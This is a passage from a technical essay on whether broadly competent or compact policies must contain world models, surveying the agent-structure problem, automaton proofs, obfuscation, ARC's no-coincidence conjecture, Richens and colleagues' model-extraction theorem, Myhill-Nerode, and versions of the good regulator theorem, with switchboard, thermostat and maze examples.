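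{π : perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r* and len(π) ≤ *k*}

Here perf(π, *t*) is the overall performance of policy π by time *t*, *r* is the required performance, and *k* is the permitted description length. Limiting the length to *k* rules out lookup tables.

Altair expects the surviving policies to become more agent-like as run time and required performance rise and permitted length falls. He can't push the numbers to their extremes, though. No ten-line program performs well, so he keeps *k* at least as large as the length of an ideal agent. The performance that any policy can reach by time *t* is also limited, so he replaces *r* with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance. He then supposes that some measure, struct(π), rates each policy from 0 for no agent structure to 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem he hopes for would supply a function ε(*t*, δ, *k*) such that every surviving policy has

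struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *k*),

with ε approaching zero as the policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance.

Altair says this is not yet a conjecture because he hasn't defined most of the terms. For example, he says that struct assigns a number to every policy, but not how to calculate that number. He also accepts that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, and says he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

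Good definitions might not be enough. A limit on length that leaves room for an agent also admits every shorter policy, so it favours agents only where every other competent policy is longer. On the switchboard, a limit high enough to allow the wiring program and its equation solver would probably also allow the inverse-matrix program, which performs perfectly. The diverse class of environments helps, because no single stored inverse would work if the wiring differed from board to board.

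### Two loops

Altair suggests that a larger class of environments could also rule out lookup tables, and the Dovetail fellowship's proof about finite automata works in a similar way. The proof requires only that the number of internal states be finite, but in an endless world that is already a strong compactness requirement.

The automaton reads a coded description of the history, the starting state and the goal, one character at a time. Each internal state is assigned an action, and the policy takes the action of the state the automaton ends in. The world is a sequence of finite environments, each containing the one before and having a finite set of goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over all pairs of starting state and goal. High performance in any one environment is not evidence of structure, because a big enough table can come arbitrarily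 close to the optimum. The proof therefore compares how fast performance grows along the sequence.

1. A table policy lists finitely many inputs and takes a default action *d* for all the rest. Every input includes the starting state and the goal, so the list involves only a finite number *K* of start–goal pairs.
2. For every other pair, the table policy does exactly what the constant policy "always do *d*" would do. Its performance can therefore never exceed that constant policy's by more than *K*, however large the world becomes.
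3. A policy whose performance outgrows that of every constant policy is therefore not a table policy.
4. Such a policy must send infinitely many inputs to each of at least two actions. If only one action received infinitely many, a finite table could list all the other inputs and use that action as its default.
5. Infinitely many inputs must include some with more characters than the automaton has states. While reading one of these, the automaton has to return to a state it has already visited, so there is a loop on the way to each of the two actions.

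The post requires the policy's performance to grow faster, in the big-O sense, than any constant policy's. By step 2, the argument still works if the policy's lead over every constant policy merely grows without limit.

A very simple machine can meet that condition. Suppose a world grows by adding separate corridors, each longer than the last. The policy always starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is at either the left or the right end. "Always go left" succeeds half the time, so a perfect policy's lead over it keeps growing as corridors are added. If the input ends in 0 when the goal is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, a two-state automaton can act perfectly by going left on 0 and right on 1. It doesn't track its position or represent the corridor.

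The post counts the two loops as distinct because they lead to different actions, but they can consist of the same states. For example, a machine that alternates between two states with every character it reads has one circle of states that serves both actions. A table policy has a loop too, since its default state returns to itself whatever comes next, so the theorem guarantees only a little more than a table policy already has. The same holds for the post's extension to pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a simple form of unlimited memory. The author hopes that stronger assumptions about the environment could force a policy to contain something like a world model.

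### Structure that nobody can read

Someone who reads a policy's program may not be able to see the regularity it exploits, even if that regularity is rich. Cryptographers try to hide such structure with obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to understand. Ideally, the new program would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running it, but Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues (2025) describe a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, no efficient observer should be able to tell which obfuscated version came from which program.

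On the switchboard, obfuscation would hide whether the policy consults a model, which is what the last step of the argument from compactness is about. If we take the inverse-matrix program and the wiring program for a board with *n* lights, pad the shorter one with idle instructions until their lengths match, and obfuscate both, nobody could tell by studying the code which result came from the program that predicts. For large *n*, both results would still be far smaller than either table, because an efficient obfuscator increases a program's length only polynomially. The wiring could still be recovered from the behaviour, which obfuscation doesn't change.

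A stricter limit on size wouldn't necessarily help. Canetti and colleagues note that if P = NP, indistinguishability obfuscation exists, because an efficient procedure could then shrink any circuit to the smallest one with the same behaviour. If the procedure always broke ties between equally small circuits in the same way, two circuits that behaved alike would end up identical, and no one could tell from the result which one it came from. So shrinking a policy as far as possible in this way would erase the evidence of how it originally worked. The smallest circuit might still be easy to read, but its size doesn't guarantee that.

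If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, the security of an obfuscator has to rest on unproved assumptions. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Some rival designs relied on newer assumptions, and researchers found counterexamples to two of those assumptions. Canetti and colleagues explore a different method that makes many small random changes to a circuit without altering what it computes. Its security depends on a new assumption about long random circuits, which builds on a conjecture by the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

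Canetti, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits*, study encryption schemes in which the public key is an obfuscated cipher. Anyone could run it to encrypt messages without being able to use its code to decrypt them. Such a program would be compact and work on every message, but its most important part would be a secret that no reader could extract. According to Michael Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

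### The no-coincidence conjecture

Winer works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for explanations of how neural networks behave. ARC bases its hope that such explanations exist on another of Gowers's ideas, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were threes, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A convincing informal argument would count as a reason, even without a proof. Eric Neyman set out a precise version of this idea in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

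The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, with 3*n* bits going in and 3*n* bits coming out. Call a circuit surprising if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that ends in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all the possible strings, each of these would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is roughly

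(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, about a thousand of the million inputs should produce such an output, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. As *n* grows, the chance shrinks so fast that nobody would expect even one circuit of reasonable size to be surprising by luck. Surprising circuits do exist, but the obvious examples are easy to explain. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

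According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking procedure that receives a circuit and a string of advice, and either accepts or rejects. For every surprising circuit, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes the procedure accept, while for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does. The advice is meant to identify the structure that makes the circuit surprising. If the 99 percent were 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC's researchers also believe it is false, but they think the 99 percent version is true because the checker only has to detect that a circuit isn't typical.

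Neyman first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. He dropped it partly because a checker could try a few inputs and accept if they all gave 1, without any advice about the circuit's structure. A policy's competence has the same drawback, since a judge can estimate it by sampling, as Shieber's judge did. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), an earlier ARC paper, points out that sampling gives the same estimate even if someone has obfuscated the circuit, and that it doesn't explain the result. A short proof would show which features of the circuit were responsible.

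The conjecture is compatible with obfuscation because it guarantees that suitable advice exists, even if obfuscation prevents anyone from finding it in the finished program. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could include the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, so that the checker could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. ARC's plan for neural networks is similar. Winer accepts that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a network's weights, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. He proposes to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it appears.

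Neyman expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out that some circuit is surprising by luck. So the evidence is indirect. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers report that when they generated small surprising circuits at random, the reason for the surprising behaviour was immediately evident. They concede that large circuits might be different, and that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, so a sceptic who accepts the assumption could challenge the conjecture by refuting any of those.

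It is still a conjecture, and ARC's work on using it is at an early stage. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, writes that he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding them for neural networks is tractable.

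A related idea, ARC's matching sampling principle, holds that analysing how a computation works can estimate its average output at least as well as sampling can. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model disproved a stronger version, in which analysis always beats sampling by a certain margin. The counterexample does not disprove the original principle, and the no-coincidence conjecture is a separate claim.

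A proof of the conjecture wouldn't guarantee anything that people would recognize as a world model. The advice only has to satisfy the checking procedure, and ARC doesn't expect humans to understand its explanations. One reader asked whether a compressed lookup table inside a network would count as an explanation of its success. ARC's researchers replied that an explanation would include regularities that the network had simply learned from its data, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack".

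## What competence requires of a policy of any size

A policy's choices can reveal a great deal about its world, whatever the policy's size. Researchers have long hoped to use this to prove that good control requires a model. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Richens and colleagues' own theorem assumes that an agent succeeds at many different goals and concludes that an outsider can extract a transition model from its policy.

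### The world, the goals and the agent

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses from at least two actions. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so the agent can always recover from a mistake.

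A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

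The agent is a deterministic policy that receives the history and a goal. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to some depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve. If the best possible policy would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 has to succeed at least 40 percent of the time. They don't assume that the agent plans or is rational.

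### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an outsider wants to know *p*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The outsider can only give the agent goals and watch what it does first. So the outsider chooses some other action *b*, a number of attempts *N* and a threshold *k*, and gives the agent this goal:

- either take action *a* now, and then, in *N* attempts at action *a* in state *s*, reach *s*′ at most *k* times;
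- or take action *b* now, and then, in *N* attempts at action *a* in state *s*, reach *s*′ more than *k* times.

The agent returns to *s* between attempts, which it can always do eventually. The goal's depth is 2*N* + 1 because it has one sub-goal for the opening action and two for each attempt.

The agent's opening action is a bet on whether more than *k* or at most *k* of its *N* attempts will succeed. After that it can only make the attempts, and it can't change their odds. The number of successes therefore behaves like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. As *k* rises, the better bet changes from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*", so the outsider raises *k* one step at a time until the agent switches. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within one of *Np*, so dividing the switching point by *N* gives an estimate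 of *p*. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

For example, let *p* = 0.3 and *N* = 100. The chance of at most 29 successes is 46 percent, and the chance of at most 30 is 55 percent. A perfect agent switches at 30, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.2 may place the worse bet as long as its chance of winning is at least 80 percent of the better one's. It can therefore choose either bet when *k* is 29 or 30, but must choose the better one when *k* is 28 or 31. So it switches at 29, 30 or 31, and the estimate is between 0.29 and 0.31.

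### How accurate the model is

For any *N* and any δ below 1, the estimate *p̂* satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ)) ).

In the example, this allows an error of 0.05, five times the largest possible error. For large *N* and small δ, Richens and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which shrinks like δ/√*N* + 1/*N*.

The general bound also covers very poor agents. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,000 attempts, its choices still reveal every transition probability to within 0.05. An error of 0.01 matters little when *p* is 0.3, but it could hide a transition with a probability of 0.001, so an imperfect agent may contain no information about such rare transitions.

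Keeping δ fixed while the goals get deeper is a severe requirement, however. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for every δ below 1, any suboptimal deterministic policy that looks only at the present state and the goal will miss the bound on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They therefore work with one transition at a time, and show that competence at goals that depend on a single transition implies accurate knowledge of that transition. Their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent against a known world, not discover the probabilities of an unknown one.

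In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the worst case with an average. If an agent does well on average over the either-or goals, the recovered probabilities are accurate on average, even if the agent fails completely at some goals.

Richens and colleagues had already seen this in an experiment. They generated random worlds with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. A simplified version of the procedure still worked, with an average error, for goals of depth 50, of 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. This is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. It isn't evidence that model-free agents acquire models, because the researchers had built these agents to learn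 a model and plan with it.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth one, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure could do better for agents that care only about the next step. To be optimal at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", an agent needs to know only which action gives the best chance of success. If all actions happen to have the same effect, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability *p* of reaching *s*′, from 0 to 1.

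If the agent picks *a* over *b* when it has to reach *s*′, then *a* is at least as likely as *b* to lead there. One-step choices like this rank the actions but don't show how large the probabilities are. Longer goals reveal the size by varying how many times an event must happen, so that the agent has to weigh a likely event that must happen many times against an unlikely one that must happen only a few times.

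### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is deterministic and sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If the agent randomizes, the outsider has to look at the probability of each bet and find the threshold where "at most *k*" becomes the more likely choice. This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that placed every bet by tossing a fair coin would win half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible rate, and the outsider would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, allowing an error of 0.08 instead of 0.05 in the example with *p* = 0.3, 100 attempts and δ = 0.2. The error still goes to zero as the number of attempts grows, so a nearly optimal agent has to learn about its world even if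 it randomizes.

In the extension to hidden states, the agent's observations may carry little information about the true state, and in the extreme case every state looks the same. The goals are still about the true states. After placing its bet, the agent can move at random, because a random walk will eventually take action *a* in state *s* as often as the goal requires, and the goals don't penalize slowness. The agent can achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Only the bet requires intelligence, and to place it well the agent needs to know *p*.

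Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes two limits. If the goals were about observations, an agent for which everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

Nayebi uses goals about observations and finds that simple bets may then not be enough to identify the agent's world. Two worlds can have the same best bet in every case but different probabilities for the events, so even a perfect agent may bet identically in both. The outsider can recover the probabilities by also asking the agent to choose between each event and a series of lotteries with known odds. These probabilities are predictions about future observations, and they may not determine the hidden transitions.

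Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The goal "at most *k* successes" combines a huge number of possible sequences, but the outsider can instead ask the agent to choose between some number of successes in a row and some number of failures in a row. With *p* = 0.3, a perfect agent would choose to try for three failures in a row (34 percent) over one success (30 percent), and one success over four failures in a row (24 percent). From these two choices, the outsider can tell that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318.

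### The theorem applies to lookup tables too

These proofs don't depend on the policy's size, so the theorem also covers a giant lookup table. Histories can go on forever, but a table that covered only a very long stretch of time would succeed only slightly less often, which any δ above zero allows. The table would be absurdly large because, by Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

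The theorem therefore guarantees that a model can be recovered from the policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right as a claim about information, because training such an agent in effect teaches it how its world works. But a policy that maps situations directly to actions, without making predictions, can satisfy every condition of the theorem. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that results of this kind recover the model from how a policy varies with its task. Such results don't establish what the agent holds in memory.

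The three-light switchboard is small enough to do the extraction by hand. The outsider takes the policy that stores the inverse matrix as three rules and asks it to change one light at a time:

| Light to change | Switches the policy presses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 |

Switches 2 and 3 together change only light 1, and all three switches together change only light 2, so switch 1 must toggle lights 1 and 2. Switches 1 and 3 together change only light 3, so switch 3 must toggle all three lights. Since switches 2 and 3 together change only light 1, switch 2 must toggle lights 2 and 3. The complete wiring can thus be recovered from rules that don't include what any switch does, using *n* queries for a board with *n* lights.

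This takes much less work than the general procedure. With 20 lights the board has about a million states, and an outsider who treated each press of a single switch as an action would have to estimate about 22 trillion transition probabilities. The shortcut works only because the outsider knows that the policy is perfect and that toggles add up. Without that knowledge, the policy's choices would not determine any of the probabilities, because each task ends after one set of presses and the policy looks only one step ahead.

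### What a single goal reveals

A policy that pursues only one goal reveals far less about its world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate exactly how much. Their agent sees the state, has no memory and never randomizes. Its reward depends on the state, and it maximizes either the total reward over time, with or without discounting, or the long-run average. With *n* states and *m* actions, it has *m*ⁿ possible policies, since it picks one of *m* actions in each state.

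The proof starts with an observer who has a uniform prior over environments, meaning that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. Each bit of information halves the range of possible environments, so the fraction that remains shows how much the observer has learned. The proof has three steps.

1. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Two policies can tie, for instance if two actions have identical effects, but such environments take up no volume in the space of all environments, just as a line takes up no area.
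2. Every policy is optimal in an equal volume of environments. Take two policies and an environment where one of them is optimal. In each state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. The other policy now moves through the new environment exactly as the optimal one moved through the old, so it is optimal there. Swapping again restores the original, and swapping doesn't change volumes, so the two policies are optimal in regions of equal size.
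3. The optimal policies therefore divide the space into *m*ⁿ equal parts. Learning which part contains the environment gives log₂ *m*ⁿ, or *n* log₂ *m*, bits.

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, and learning the optimal one gives 20 bits.

The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. It holds even for an agent that maximizes only the next reward, provided the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with what Richens and colleagues proved about one-step agents. The policy shows which action is best in each state, which gives log₂ *m* bits of information per state but doesn't determine any single probability.

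Twenty bits is very little compared with a full model. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 combinations of state and action, each with nine probabilities that can vary freely, so describing it takes 360 numbers. An optimal policy for one reward provides far too little information to determine them. Harwood and colleagues also stress that their result concerns only the amount of information, not the form in which an agent holds it.

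### Small policies need regular worlds

The figure *n* log₂ *m* is also the exact length of the policy's lookup table, which has *n* entries of log₂ *m* bits each. Harwood and colleagues do not discuss what this implies for compactness. Under the uniform prior, every policy is equally likely to be the optimal one. Since almost no policies have short programs, almost no environments have an optimal policy with a short program. In a typical environment of this kind, the smallest optimal policy is essentially the lookup table.

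The switchboard is an exception because its wiring is regular. If the target is a dark board with 20 lights and each set of presses counts as one action, there are about a million states and a million actions. *n* log₂ *m* is then 2.6 megabytes, the size of the difference table. The inverse matrix encodes the same policy in 400 bits because the same wiring applies to every pattern. On a scrambled board, the right set of presses is chosen separately and at random for each pattern. A perfect policy for a typical scrambled board needs the full 2.6 megabytes.

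One objection is that competence rarely means perfection, and an almost perfect policy might be much shorter than a perfect one. Under the uniform prior it usually is, because the choice of action hardly matters in a typical large environment. Every action spreads the probability of the next state over all the states. Suppose there are 10,000 states and 4 actions, and half the states give a reward of almost 1 and the rest almost 0. The best policy then averages a reward of about 0.505 per step, and "always take the first action" averages about 0.5.

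The scrambled board shows that this doesn't make small policies competent in worlds where actions matter. A wrong set of presses leaves the task unsolved, and a program that solved nine patterns in ten would still need well over four-fifths of the table's bits. Harwood and colleagues prove that their figure holds for any prior, uniform or not, that stays the same when the actions are relabeled, and that no prior can give a higher figure.

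For broadly competent policies, the theorem of Richens and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion without any prior. Their procedure for extracting a model from a policy is a short program that works for every agent and environment that meets the theorem's conditions. Combined with a competent policy, it forms a program that prints an approximate transition model, so that model has a description only slightly longer than the policy. If the policy is small, the world's dynamics must also be compressible, at least to the accuracy that the policy's competence guarantees.

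The second line of the argument from compactness, "This policy has broad competence, and it is small", is therefore partly a claim about the world, because such a policy can exist only if the world is regular enough. How regular it must be depends on how broad the competence is. The world's transitions must follow a pattern if the policy can reach goals of every kind, but for a single goal only the right actions must follow one, and the rest of the world can be as disorderly as the scrambled board. For example, if pressing switch 1 is always the right action, a one-line program is perfect however complicated everything else is.

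## What the smallest competent policy keeps and discards

A policy with a single goal can ignore most of its world, and a tight limit on size can force it to. The machines in the two-loop theorem are deterministic finite automata, and a result from the 1950s specifies exactly what the smallest such machine keeps. Size here means the number of internal states, which measures working memory, unlike description length.

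### Merging histories

Suppose there is one right action after every history of observations. Two histories are equivalent if they call for the same action now and for the same actions after any further observations. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that the smallest deterministic automaton has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories. Their theorem concerns automata that accept or reject strings, but the proof works for any set of actions:

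1. An automaton that is in the same state after two histories will respond identically to whatever follows. Histories from different classes therefore need different states, so there are at least as many states as classes.
2. One state per class is enough. Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same observation follows both, so the present class and the new observation determine the next class.
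3. If an automaton has exactly that many states, they match the classes one to one, and the classes dictate every transition. Any two smallest automata are therefore identical except for the names of their states.

For example, put the three-light switchboard in another room with all its lights off. Someone presses the switches one at a time, and the policy learns which switch it was but never sees the lights. The wiring is the same as before. The policy could have any of these jobs:

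- Ring a bell while light 1 is on.
- Ring a bell while light 1 is on, and raise a flag while light 2 is on.
- Ring a bell while the whole board is dark.

The order of presses doesn't matter and double presses cancel, so every history is equivalent to one of the eight in this table. Within a column, histories with the same letter share a state.

| Switches pressed | Lights on | Light 1 only | Lights 1 and 2 | Whole board dark |
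|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | A | A | A |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | A | C | C |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | B | B | D |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | B | D | E |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | A | A | F |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | B | D | G |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | A | C | H |

The smallest policy for the first job has two states. Switches 1 and 3 move it from one to the other, and switch 2 leaves its state unchanged. It has no record of lights 2 and 3, and it treats switches 1 and 3 as the same switch. A policy that tracked the whole board would ring the bell just as reliably but need eight states, so pressure for smallness removes that extra knowledge.

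The third job also involves only ringing or silence, and seven of the eight patterns call for silence, yet it needs all eight states. For any two different patterns, the presses that would turn off every light in the first would leave at least one on in the second, so the right actions eventually differ. The smallest policy therefore has to keep any distinction that could affect a later action, even if it doesn't affect the current one. On a board with 20 lights, the first job still needs two states, while the third needs 1,048,576.

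The automaton for the third job strongly supports the argument from compactness. Its states match the board's patterns and its transitions match the effects of the switches, so competence and the limit on states together forced it to contain a transition model. But it uses that model only to track presses that have already happened. It never predicts the outcome of an action it might take, so the model is not a consulted model.

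The theorem also leaves open how a program implements the automaton. With 20 lights, a short program could implement the smallest automaton by storing one bit per light and flipping the right bits after each press. A much longer program could implement the same automaton by listing all 21 million transitions in a table.

### Thermostats and mazes

A typical thermostat turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and between those temperatures it leaves the heating as it is. However long it runs, it needs only two states, which record whether the last reading outside that range was too cold or too warm. It keeps no record of the weather, the insulation or an open window, because the next reading will show their effect on the room. This works as long as the heater is strong enough and the room doesn't cool too quickly.

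Suppose the thermostat must also have the room warm by seven in the morning while starting the heating as late as possible. The right starting time depends on how fast the room has warmed on earlier mornings. Histories that the policy could merge for the first job now require different actions, so the policy needs more states.

Altair's rule for mazes, "stay against the left wall", needs no memory, because each move depends only on what the policy currently senses. The policy senses openings to its left, ahead and to its right. It turns left if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns right, and turns around at a dead end. In a maze without loops, the policy follows each corridor at most once in each direction, so it reaches the exit.

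In the maze, unlike the hidden board, many routes count as success. Myhill and Nerode's theorem gives the smallest machine for one fixed behaviour. When a task allows several behaviours, a limit on size also favours the ones that need little memory, even if they involve walking down every dead end.

When the goals are stricter and broader, the smallest competent policy has to keep the map. On a four-by-four grid of squares, there are 100,352 mazes that connect every square without loops. Suppose a policy explores one of them and then has to give, from memory, the shortest route from one corner to a destination. If the destination is always the opposite corner, there are 184 possible answers, so 8 bits of memory are enough. If the policy learns the destination only after exploring, it needs a different memory state for each of the 100,352 mazes, or 17 bits, because any two mazes differ in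 the route to at least one square.

Adding goals therefore forces a policy to distinguish states that it would otherwise merge to stay small. In the maze, the policy has to remember the whole layout because there are so many possible destinations, and the limit on memory only keeps it from remembering anything else.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to show that even a single job requires a model. Their regulator sees the state of a system and responds with an action, and together they determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record it.

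The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose that, in some state of the system, the regulator chooses at random between actions with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state.
2. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

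Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, illustrates the first step with a system that has three equally likely states. The regulator produces one outcome in two of the states, but in the third it tosses a coin between that outcome and another. The more common outcome then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the more common outcome in the third state, the entropy would be zero.

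According to the theorem, the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model, and infer that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. They acknowledge that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, but these are unnecessarily complex.

This notion of a model is so weak that even a constant action satisfies it. "Simplest" only rules out needless randomness, so a simplest regulator can still be large. The switchboard's full table, for example, is a simplest optimal regulator. So is a program that always leaves light 1 wrong and sets the others correctly, because its outcome never varies.

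The thermostat is an awkward case for the theorem. Conant and Ashby mostly set aside regulators that react to errors, which they call primitive, because they can respond only after an error occurs. They prefer regulators that respond to the cause of an error. A cow's brain makes the body produce more heat if the blood cools, but the skin usually detects cold air first, and the body warms up before the blood can cool. A reader of Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates without modeling anything and falls outside the theorem.

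*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator but uses a different notion of model. An observer decides which situations count as good, such as a room being between 19°C and 25°C. Within these, the observer picks a set of joint states of regulator and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. The paper proves that these beliefs always change consistently with what the regulator does and senses, although the updates may lose information.

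By this definition, even a doorstop has a model, because its single internal state counts as a belief that never changes. A two-state thermostat has at most two beliefs. A detective's beliefs change as evidence rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial, and that a model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator should always begin with building a model.

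### Memory for a task not yet known

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the theorem by making the regulator store information before it learns its task. Wentworth first considers a regulator that sees only evidence *X* about the system's state *S* and maximizes expected utility. If two pieces of evidence give the same probabilities for *S*, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it computed the probabilities and then discarded the evidence. Harwood proves a similar result for minimizing entropy, and stresses that such theorems describe a regulator's behaviour without determining its internal structure.

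In Wentworth's main theorem, the regulator stores a memory *M* of the evidence *X* and then loses access to *X*. Later it receives *Y*, which determines the task, and has to choose an action from *M* and *Y* alone. He makes four assumptions:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
- The memory contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
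- The possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence give different probabilities for *S*, the best response to at least one task differs.

It follows that two pieces of evidence *x* and *x*′ leave the same memory exactly when they give the same probabilities for the state:

*M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*′) if and only if P(*S* | *x*) = P(*S* | *x*′).

If two pieces of evidence give the same probabilities, they call for the same response to every task, so a minimal memory doesn't distinguish them. If they give different probabilities, some task calls for different responses, and the regulator can respond differently only if its memory differs. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal strategy, but says the conclusion holds without this assumption.

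The reasoning is much like Myhill and Nerode's, with the later task in place of the further observations. The fourth assumption matters most, because it guarantees that every difference in the probabilities matters to some task. For example, suppose *S* is whether it will rain tomorrow, and the evidence puts the chance at either 60 or 90 percent. If the only later decision is whether to take an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth taking whenever rain is more likely than not, the memory can merge the two cases. If someone might instead offer a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price announced later, the memory has to keep them separate. At 75 cents, the ticket is worth buying if the chance is 90 percent but not if it is 60. If any price is possible, then for any two different probabilities there is a price at which the ticket is worth buying under one but not the other.

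Unlike the original theorem, this one proves something about what is inside the regulator. The regulator's actions also depend on the stored information. But the theorem allows any encoding that gives different probabilities different codes. Suppose the wiring varies between switchboards, and the policy sees a demonstration of every switch before it receives a pattern to produce. Its memory then has to determine the wiring. It could store the wiring itself and solve equations when the pattern arrives, or it could store the inverse of the wiring matrix and never predict anything. Both memories satisfy the theorem, because each can be computed from the other.

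If the wiring never varies, the memory doesn't have to include it. The policy's fixed rule for turning *M* and *Y* into actions can account for it instead, and the theorem doesn't limit that rule's form or length, so it could be a giant table. Wentworth told readers he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system, which this theorem doesn't address.

One reader proposed applying the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as *X*, the weights as the memory and new inputs as *Y*. Wentworth thought this basically right, but said each architecture would need careful work to fit the theorem's setup. Real networks also don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because they make mistakes and ordinary training doesn't minimize the information in their weights. The proof doesn't cover networks that only come close to meeting these assumptions.

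### When the smallest predictor is not the smallest machine

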